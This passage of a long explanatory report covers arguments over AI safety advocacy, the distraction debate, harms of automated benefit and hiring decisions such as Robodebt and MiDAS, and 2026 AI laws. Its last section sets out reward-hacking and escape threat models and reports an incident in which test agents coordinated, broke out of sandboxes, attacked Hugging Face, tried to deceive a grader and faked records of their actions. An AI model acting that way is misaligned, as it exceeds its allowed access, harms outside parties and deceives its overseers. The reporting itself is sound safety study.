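Some of the companies' opponents have commercial interests too. Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 Twitter posts attacking AI safety advocates, and sorted them into nine lines of attack, including that effective altruism is a "doomer cult" and that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary. Each line of attack became much more frequent just after Coxon resigned. Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, to Andreessen's firm or to industry-funded political groups such as Leading the Future.

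Johnston concludes that the charge of running a paid campaign fits the critics who make it as well as the safety groups they accuse. He admits that safety groups are also well funded, and that some of the busiest critics had no known ties to the industry. His method can't show that anyone coordinated the posts, because people reacting separately to the same news would have produced the same spike. He also searched only for the critics' attacks, so his figures don't show whether safety advocates behaved differently.

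There are also sceptics with no financial stake, so both sides include people who have one and people who don't. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, accepts that AI has real dangers but thinks "doomerism" may be counterproductive. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell considers the extinction scenario very unlikely.

### What follows from a motive

How much to discount a warning because the developer has a financial interest depends on how readily the developer would raise a false alarm. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain model is dangerous, and its developer then warns that it is. If the developer would give that warning 90% of the time when the danger was real and 30% of the time when it wasn't, the chance rises to 25%, since 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.27) = 0.25. If the developer is so keen on publicity that it would warn 90%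 of the time in either case, the chance stays at 10%. The chance would fall only if the developer were more likely to warn when there was no danger than when there was.

Coulter's own examples include both a false alarm and a real danger. By her account, the airlines were wrong, because fatal crashes declined after deregulation. But the law that Philip Morris supported was about cigarettes, which kill people.

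Karpf grants that the insiders believe their warnings, but says that this is no reason for anyone else to. He compares Rationalism, the intellectual movement to which much of the AI safety community belongs, to a cult whose members have talked each other into extreme conclusions. If he is right, many sincere warnings from that community are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones. The objection is weaker against Hinton and Bengio, who built their careers outside that community.

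A sincere person can also propose a self-serving plan, as the argument over why worried people keep building AI shows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, says that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should "maybe stop doing that". SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, would prefer a worldwide pause but wants a fallback in case the race continues. Under it, safety-minded companies would get as far ahead as possible, then use up their lead on safety research and release their most powerful AI just before less careful rivals catch up.

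Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this fallback is much the same as an openly domineering plan for America to win the race. In both, people who see themselves as the good guys hurry to build dangerous AI before the bad guys do. Buterin argues that an honest belief in one's own good intentions leads to the course an ambitious company would choose anyway. He doesn't accuse Alexander of bad faith.

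Safety rules can go wrong in the same way. An executive who has spent years on one kind of test will naturally think every developer needs it, and may not notice that only large companies can afford it. Amodei wrote on 30 November that nobody should trust big technology companies to regulate themselves, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). But as Terry points out, the rules Amodei wants the government to impose on the whole industry are his own. Legislators can take his fear seriously and still ask someone else to draft the law.

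### The distraction argument

In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial made the distraction argument, urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, says it called fearmongering about existential risks unconstructive. Swoboda and colleagues, who found that critics had made the argument mostly in the press and on blogs, tried to restate it precisely enough to test.

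In their version, the first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation, leads companies to steer public discussion toward future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second premise is that if it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. The conclusion follows logically, so only the premises are open to challenge.

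Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the growth. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. More investment could also pay for work on present problems.

Executives are prominent in the AI debate, as they have been in other industries' policy debates, and tobacco and energy executives usually played risks down. Swoboda and colleagues also see little sign that companies consistently direct attention to the future. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, the company's chief executive called the results unacceptable and took the feature offline. According to whistleblowers, OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling regulators about safety risks, which it would have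 had less reason to do if it wanted everyone to talk about catastrophe.

In 2024, Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. The British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit fits the critics' argument better because it concentrated on existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally take up global dangers, just as climate summits discuss warming more than air pollution.

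They also reject the second premise, because attention to one risk can increase attention to others. They concede that some distraction is possible, since a safety measure may address only one kind of harm. For example, removing biased or abusive text from a model's training data may do nothing to prevent the model from escaping control.

Their analysis shows that the argument lacks evidence, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is false. They chose a few examples, mostly American and from 2023 and 2024, and nobody knows how many bills on present harms Newsom would have signed if no one had talked about extinction. Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk and organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. Critics could also make a simpler argument that doesn't depend on any of the four effects. Legislators, journalists and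 foundations have limited time and money, so spending more on extinction leaves less for other issues.

### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about existential risk draw people's attention away from AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi recruited everyone through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, balanced the samples by gender and political ideology, and let nobody take part twice.

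Each participant belonged to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with opening text, about existential threats from AI. A second read about immediate risks, such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the groups' reactions.

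Participants then rated statements about possible effects of AI. The table shows the changes in their ratings associated with reading the existential headlines. "Capability" is how likely they thought AI was to cause a harm or be able to cause it. "Likelihood" is how likely they thought the harm was to happen within ten years, and "impact" is how significant they thought it would be if it did. The adjusted p-value is roughly the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

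| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks: capability | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Immediate risks: capability | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
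| Immediate risks: capability | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks: impact | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate risks: impact | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risks. If they had also distracted people from immediate risks, the ratings for those risks should have fallen. Seven of the table's rows concern immediate risks, and the rating rose in six of them, though only the increase in the first experiment was statistically clear. The rating of impact in the second experiment fell by 0.42 points, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. That rating rose slightly in the third experiment, which was larger, so the fall may have been due to chance.

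In the third experiment, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally. The researchers don't seem to have hoped to vindicate people who fear extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post, welcomes the result but criticizes Hoes for announcing it by contrasting real threats with "sci-fi doom".

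The experiments are good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or lost jobs, at least immediately afterward. They can't show what years of such coverage might do. Participants could also give both kinds of risk a ten, whereas the simpler version of the distraction argument is about people who have to choose between them, such as a legislator with one free afternoon or a foundation with one grant.

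### Legislators, research money and the news

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, also count the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but regard the effects on policy agendas, funding, expertise and regulators as still open. Bristow and colleagues describe some of the ways such effects could arise. Critics say that people worried about extinction have been better at placing sympathisers in influential positions and at shaping how governments describe the problem, neither of which a survey of newspaper readers would detect.

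The existing measurements are indirect. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis which found that Google searches for AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew as talk of existential risk increased, and that organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive money. This suggests that concern about present harms didn't collapse. The analysis is now three years old, and it doesn't show whether those organisations would have received more money without the talk of existential risk.

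*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears about AI exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, such as cyberattacks and child abuse material. The Lords committee responsible added that no one could rule out catastrophic risks. At least some legislators can evidently consider both immediate and catastrophic risks.

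The evidence about news coverage is even weaker. Hoes and Gilardi, citing a study of British headlines, observe that alarmist coverage of AI often takes up existential themes, but we can't tell from what newspapers printed what they left out. After Coxon's resignation, the media covered AI risks seriously for weeks. The polling that Johnston cites measured how prominent AI as a whole had become, so it can't show whether present harms became more or less prominent.

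A count of legislative hearings would be more informative, but critics would have to define distraction. Suppose a committee holds ten hearings on AI a year, six of them about present harms. Alarm about extinction then leads it to hold 20, eight of them about present harms. The share about present harms has fallen from 60% to 40%, but there are two more of these hearings than before. If the committee could hold only ten hearings and gave six to extinction, at most four would be about present harms, two fewer than before. The first outcome seems more likely when a subject is new and growing, and the second when an agency has a fixed staff and budget.

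Talk of extinction may also hold too little public attention to distract from other issues. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that such talk has never mobilised the public for long. Their test of messages on 1,063 people supported the view that messages raise more concern when they are about things closer to people's own lives, such as jobs, relationships or mental health. The reaction to Coxon may have been an exception. But if the paper is right, safety campaigners who want public support have a practical reason to talk about present harms as well.

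*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI does now could make other existential risks worse. For instance, a country whose citizens no longer trust its institutions might respond badly to a pandemic. This argument gives people who care only about extinction a reason to work on some present harms, but mainly on those that weaken a whole society. A faulty program that cuts off a disabled person's home care is unlikely to make extinction more probable, and critics fear that such cases will be neglected.

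## How AI in consequential decisions harms people

Critics who put present harms first can cite a record of finished cases, which forecasts of catastrophe lack. Commissions and courts have counted many of the victims and added up their losses.

### How one error reaches thousands of people

A benefits agency that receives more claims than its staff can check may use software to compare each claim with tax records, or to score how likely each one is to be fraudulent, and then pursue the claims that look suspicious. This can be fairer than relying on a caseworker's instincts. But a mistake in the software recurs in every claim of the same kind, so it can affect far more people than one careless caseworker could.

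The agency then writes to the people whose claims look suspicious. To correct a mistake, they have to understand the letter, find old payslips or receipts, and argue with an office that may already have decided against them. Illness, disability, poor literacy and frequent moves make this harder, and they are common among people who need benefits. Uncorrected errors therefore tend to fall on the people least able to appeal.

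Staff could catch these errors, but they often defer to the software, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues had people monitor a simulated flight, some with a computerised aid that was usually right. People with the aid missed more of the events it failed to announce than people without it. They also followed its wrong advice when instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it. Few people get into trouble for following procedure, so a caseworker with hundreds of files has even less reason to question a result.

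Responsibility also becomes hard to assign. The supplier can say it built what the agency ordered, the agency can say it trusted the supplier, and the caseworker can say the computer made the finding.

### The base-rate problem

Even a good test will flag mostly honest people if fraud is rare. Suppose an agency receives a million claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. Its test catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. The test will flag 9,000 of the 10,000 fraudulent claims, but also 49,500 of the 990,000 honest ones. About 85% of the people it flags will have done nothing wrong.

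The supplier could truthfully call this test 95% accurate, since it classifies 949,500 of the million claims correctly, but software that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate. A more useful figure is the share of accusations that are true, which depends on how common fraud is and how often the test flags honest people. The table assumes a million claims and a test that catches 90% of the fraud.

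| Claims that are fraudulent | Honest claims flagged | True accusations | False accusations | Accusations that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| 1% | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |
| 10% | 5% | 90,000 | 45,000 | 67% |

The 49,500 false flags do little harm if the agency treats each one only as a reason to look more closely, because careful staff would clear most of them. But if staff defer to the flags and clear only 10%, 44,550 honest people are still accused. If a fifth of them appeal and all win, 35,640 remain accused. The agency might take the 8,910 successful appeals as proof that its safeguards work.

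### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong because of simple arithmetic. The Department of Human Services designed it to recover benefits overpaid as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme relied heavily on "income averaging", according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the Australian financial regulator's summary of the later official inquiry. The department divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported when claiming.

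Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in a full-time job from July to December, then stops working and claims a benefit of A$600 a fortnight from January to June. The Australian tax year runs from July to June, so both periods fall in the same tax year. The student earned A$2,000 a fortnight while working and nothing while claiming, and owes the government nothing.

Averaging spreads these earnings across the year as A$1,000 a fortnight. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight, a simplified version of the real rules. The student would then have been entitled to a benefit of only A$200 a fortnight on an income of A$1,000. The student would therefore get a bill for A$400 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, a total of A$5,200 that the student doesn't owe.

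Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount all year, but many benefit recipients don't, as an expert who studied the method for the inquiry explained in The Conversation. The method is especially likely to be wrong for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

Before Robodebt, staff investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year. By late 2016, the department was starting about that many cases every week. According to *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for a Royal Commission, the department eventually raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in false debts against about 433,000 people, or about A$4,000 each. It pursued roughly 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, or just under A$2,000 each. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims higher, at more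 than 500,000.

Many people never contested their debts. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes recipients who couldn't respond to the letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress. The department marked some files to exempt vulnerable people or get them extra help, but the markers often lapsed. Others appealed, and tribunal members repeatedly rejected income averaging. Those rulings helped the people who had appealed, but the department kept using the method for everyone else until 2019.

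The Federal Court found Robodebt unlawful late that year. The government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020 (The New Daily, 2023) and to a further A$475 million in compensation in September 2025. The Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in JURIST, *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution*, 2023).

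The scheme lasted so long for reasons other than its software. The Commission heard evidence that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about its legality. Commissioner Catherine Holmes had expected to find out how such an unreliable method came into use, but was startled by "the myriad of other ways in which it failed the public interest", according to the preface reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). In a sealed chapter, Holmes referred several people for civil or criminal action, so responsibility could be traced, but it took a commission with 115 witnesses.

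### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan made a similar error, but with much harsher penalties. In October 2013, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to detect fraud and, in many cases, to decide who had committed it. According to claimants in the federal lawsuit *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, the system spread the wages an employer reported for a quarter evenly across the weeks of that quarter and treated any conflict with a person's claim as possible fraud. It then sent the person a short questionnaire, often through an online account the person no longer used. If the person didn't answer within ten days, the system could issue a finding of fraud.

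Someone found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefits, a penalty of four times that amount, and interest. A supposed overpayment of $1,000 therefore became a debt of more than $5,000, which the agency could take from wages and tax refunds.

The agency later reviewed its findings from October 2013 to August 2015. MiDAS had made 40,195 of them without any human involvement, and 85% of these, about 34,000, were wrong. An earlier, partial review found an error rate of 93%, which news reports often repeat.

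Staff had taken some part in another 22,589 findings, and 44% of those were wrong too. These figures don't show exactly how much the staff helped, since they may have handled different kinds of cases. But involving a person is a weak safeguard if almost half the findings are still wrong.

In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that people could sue the state for damages if it had taken their property without due process. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that year, nine years after MiDAS began operating.

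### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration used a system that learned from data to check applications for childcare benefits. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) explains that this "risk classification model" scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. Dutch News (2021) reports that one factor was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants who weren't Dutch received higher risk scores. A civil servant then reviewed the riskiest applications without being given the reasons for their scores, and so couldn't easily tell when a suspicion was unfounded.

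An overall error rate can hide this kind of bias. Suppose that in the worked example 100,000 of the million claims come from non-citizens, who commit fraud at the same 1% rate as citizens. The test wrongly flags 4% of honest citizens and 14% of honest non-citizens. Overall, it still flags 5% of honest claims, or 49,500. But non-citizens, who make 10% of the claims, receive 13,860 of these false flags, or 28%.

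The Dutch tax administration wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros. For years, officials reclaimed the entire childcare benefit from parents who couldn't prove they had paid their own small share of the costs. The highest administrative court upheld rulings against the victims until 2019. Aleid Wolfsen, who chaired the data protection authority, called those rulings "of an unprecedented seriousness", according to Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021). The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and offered each wronged parent at least €30,000.

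The model was only part of the cause. It influenced which families officials investigated, but the all-or-nothing rule turned a missing receipt into a ruinous debt. An unbiased model would have spread the harm more evenly, but families would still have been ruined. The administration had also begun treating parents harshly before it introduced the model.

Reform has been slow since then. In its annual report for 2023, the data protection authority said that "very little has changed" and that government agencies still widely used discriminatory algorithms, according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). In May 2026, a state commission on discrimination urged the government to stop profiling citizens through large-scale data analysis, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt*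 (2026).

### Disputes over insurance and hiring

The best-known current disputes involve private companies, and most of the claims are still allegations. In November 2023 the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer. They allege that the company cut off payment too early and overruled doctors by using nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth says the program only guides staff and doesn't make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of the claims but let the breach of contract claim continue.

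The families also allege that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are right, the insurer seldom has to pay for its mistakes. Of 100,000 patients who lose coverage, 200 would appeal and 180 would get it back. The figures don't show that 90% of all denials are wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

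A US Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's insurance arm refused 10.9% of requests for this kind of care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The company was automating more of the process at the time. The figures fit the families' account, but they can't show whether the software caused the refusals or the company chose to approve less care.

In the main hiring case, *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software, which many large employers use to handle applications, and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its customers decide whom to hire. In May 2025, a federal judge in California let other applicants over 40 join the age claim, without deciding whether the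 software discriminates.

If one company screens applicants for many employers, its errors are harder to escape. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a fifth of good applicants. If their errors are independent, almost no good applicant is rejected by all ten, but if they all use the same faulty screen, a fifth may be. The relevant concentration here is among suppliers of hiring software, not developers of frontier models.

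The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission accused iTutorGroup, a company that hired online English teachers, of programming its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An applicant had discovered the alleged age limits by applying twice with different birth dates. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023 and denied wrongdoing.

### Whether simple rules count as AI

Few people would call an age limit AI. Robodebt needed little more than division, and MiDAS relied largely on fixed rules.

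| System | Who used it | How it worked | What an inquiry or court has established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Australian government | Arithmetic | Unlawful debts on a very large scale |
| MiDAS | State of Michigan | Mostly fixed rules | 85% of fully automated fraud findings were wrong |
| Dutch risk model | Dutch tax administration | Model that learned from data | Discriminatory processing of nationality data |
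| iTutorGroup | Private employer | Age limit | Nothing, because the company settled |
| nH Predict | Health insurer | Predictive model | Nothing yet about whether it wrongly denied care |
| Workday | Many employers | Scoring and ranking tools | Nothing yet about whether they discriminate |

The cases with the strongest evidence mostly involve the simplest technology. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, complains that people use "AI" to mean statistics, apps and almost anything else digital, a habit he calls "Zeitgeist AI". Rehak criticizes the AI industry, but his complaint also applies to other critics who cite Robodebt as evidence of what AI does.

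It still makes sense to group these cases together, because the harm came from applying one unreliable procedure to a huge number of people and making them prove it wrong. The government defended Robodebt for years, even though anyone could check its arithmetic by hand. A machine-learning model can cause the same harm, but with a model, there may also be nobody who can say why it flagged a particular person.

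The cases don't show that software makes worse decisions than people do. Caseworkers and recruiters make mistakes too, and some are prejudiced. A fair test would compare the errors that software and people make on the same files. Software also leaves better evidence, because investigators can find a nationality field in a model more easily than they can detect an official's prejudice.

A law limited to AI might not cover another scheme like Robodebt, but a right to an explanation, an appeal and a decision based on real evidence would protect people whatever technology was used.

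### The laws at the end of 2026

In 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a broad law on AI in consequential decisions, but the law never took effect. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement, which applies from 1 January 2027. The replacement drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which was the core of the earlier law, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Colorado's ordinary laws against discrimination still apply.

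The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, requires an organisation to tell people that it uses automated technology in a consequential decision. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to describe in plain language what part the technology played. The person can then correct false data and ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, must look at the original evidence, and must not simply default to the system's output. These requirements for the reviewer directly address automation bias, and the arrangement in Michigan would probably not have met them.

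The law covers software that merely guides or assists a decision, even if the software doesn't learn from data. But it leaves out many of the situations in which people have been harmed. It excludes activities involving fraud-prevention technology, which might include a system like MiDAS. It applies to a "person doing business in Colorado", so a state benefits agency may fall outside it. Most of it doesn't apply to organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, which include health insurers. The law fits a case like Mobley's much better. It also doesn't let employers or suppliers use a contract to pass on liability for their own discrimination.

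Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, companies will usually get 60 days to correct a violation before facing penalties, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need the equivalent of 0.4 of a full-time employee.

The attorney general must also adopt detailed rules by 1 January. In October the department said it would initially focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this promise wasn't binding, and asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the start of the new duties. A lawsuit against the state by the frontier company xAI was still pending when Polis signed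 the replacement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

California's new rules start on the same day and let people refuse an automated decision in some cases. But *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they apply only when software substantially replaces human judgement, and that they don't cover insurance or public benefits. A company can avoid the rules by giving the decision to someone who understands the software's output, considers the other evidence and has the power to overrule the software. This review is itself a safeguard if companies do it honestly. A company whose reviewer just clicks "approve" is breaking the rules, but an outsider may find that hard to prove.

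The European Union has postponed its main rules for high-risk AI, a category that under its AI Act includes systems used in employment, education, credit and law enforcement. Providers of these systems were due to meet stricter requirements from 2 August 2026, but an amendment published on 24 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, National Law Review reports. The deadline for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, is August 2028. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which the Parliament's researchers keep up to date, one reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies had twice missed deadlines for the technical standards, and they had published only one by October 2026.

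The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so it probably wouldn't have covered Robodebt. The GDPR already offers some protection by limiting decisions made purely by automated means. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so a lender can't avoid the limits just by having an employee pass the score along.

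### The argument that present harms are the real risk

In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied to the open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. They wrote that the harms of "so-called AI" already exist and "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". The harms they listed were the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted regulation to make companies open about their systems and accountable for the results.

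Rehak adds that talking about AI as if it acted by itself is a mistake, because this takes attention away from the organisations that build, buy and use it. The Robodebt inquiry's findings support this point, since calling the scheme a computer error would have left out the officials who ignored legal advice. In 2025 Rehak also made the broader claims that all existing AI systems were specialised tools and that their behaviour resulted mainly from design decisions, random factors and errors. Those claims are now hard to reconcile with general-purpose agents like those in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, which went beyond their instructions.

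Even if these critics are right about the size of present harms, frontier companies may not be the greatest danger. Governments used Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch model, and the defendants in the insurance and hiring disputes are an insurer and a software supplier. MiDAS went into service two years before OpenAI was founded. Breaking up the frontier companies would not help someone whose benefits agency uses a bad formula. Concentration could add to these harms if agencies and insurers came to rely on a few frontier models to read files and make decisions, because a flaw in one model could then affect people in many countries at once.

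People can accept every case described here and still reject the view that present harms are the real risk. Their strongest argument is that counting past victims is a poor way to rank future dangers, because a new danger starts with no victims. In 2019, a ranking by recent deaths would have put a coronavirus pandemic near the bottom. The documented cases also involved weak technology, so they show little about systems that can outwit the people supervising them. And governments have corrected some of the damage by cancelling debts, repaying money and changing the law, which would be impossible after human extinction.

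Governments can't undo all of the harm. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after receiving Robodebt notices. The reply shows only that the absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't prove safety, not that a catastrophe is likely.

More capable AI could make some of these errors rarer. Using a model to check the student's payslips would have shown that the job ended in December. But Australian officials kept using their formula after tribunals rejected it, and a government that wants to collect doubtful debts could use a better model to collect them faster.

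## What AI accidents and misuse have shown

Until 2026, warnings about AI accidents were based mostly on theory and laboratory tests. In the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked real companies and people although nobody had told them to, and investigators published detailed accounts. Much of the public record on misuse comes from Anthropic's reports about its own users. None of these events came close to a catastrophe, so the dispute is about what to expect from more capable models.

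### How a small failure might grow

Developers train AI agents partly by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding them when an automatic grader marks a task as solved. The grader only approximates what the developer wants, so an agent can sometimes pass by finding the answers instead of doing the work. Training then makes the agent more likely to look for answers again. Researchers call this reward hacking. In a weak model it is a nuisance. For example, an agent trained on a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly and never finished the course.

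The danger grows as AI agents become more capable. Passwords, computing power and inside information help with almost any task, so a capable agent may seek them without being told to. It may also avoid being switched off, because it couldn't then finish its task. In a catastrophic case, agents copy themselves onto computers their developer doesn't control, and people can no longer remove them. For this to happen, the agents must pursue something unintended and overcome the defences of the people they attack, both before anyone notices and stops them. They don't need to hate anyone or want power for its own sake.

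In misuse, a model might supply the skill that a person who wants to do great harm lacks. Suppose a weapon takes five difficult steps and a novice has a 20% chance of managing each one. The chance of managing all five is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If a model raises each chance to 60%, the total becomes nearly 8%, about 240 times as high. But if one step needs hands-on experience and the novice's chance there stays at 1% even with the model's help, the total is only about 0.13%. A model that helps a lot with most of the steps may therefore still leave the novice very unlikely to make the weapon.

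### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must use a particular flaw to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products and ran in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. They weren't supposed to reach the internet or one another.

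OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, some of which may have no solution. Agents stuck on these tasks caused most of the trouble. They found a way to leave each other messages, and then a way to access the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research wrote it after six days at OpenAI's offices. It estimates that about 1,200 agents joined the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

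Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper that describes the test, and concluded that the grader would also check how they got the flag. Hundreds of them tried to deceive the grader, many on assignments from one agent that had become an organiser. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how the flags were obtained, so the agents could have submitted the ones they already had.

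Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote that it shouldn't do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them joined in. One agent refused because it judged the activity malicious.

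The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and other credentials, and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also broke into a customer's application hosted by Modal, a cloud computing company. From 13 to 19 July they returned to OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI says its customers' data and its products were unaffected.

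The response was slow. An OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage in early July didn't know how much this mattered. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, six days after the last serious attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI connected the two events the next day.

Much of this fits the theory. OpenAI found that attempts to search for hidden files and grading code became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training reinforced them. Some agents abandoned their own tasks and collected access and credentials for the group. Others risked failing so that the rest could learn something. About 7% of the agents whose transcripts METR studied had faked some record of their own actions. The fakes METR found were small tests, and the agents reasoned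 about fooling the grader, not people, though METR couldn't rule out better fakes it had missed.

In other ways, the swarm was far from the catastrophic version. The agents were trying to get a passing mark, and they often interfered with each other. The attack faded on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs on OpenAI's computers ended, including those of all the main coordinators METR had identified.

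### The British test

A week after OpenAI's announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents in one of its own tests had been attacking outsiders. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, to find out the most the models could do. It ran the test 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs with its Mythos 5 model.

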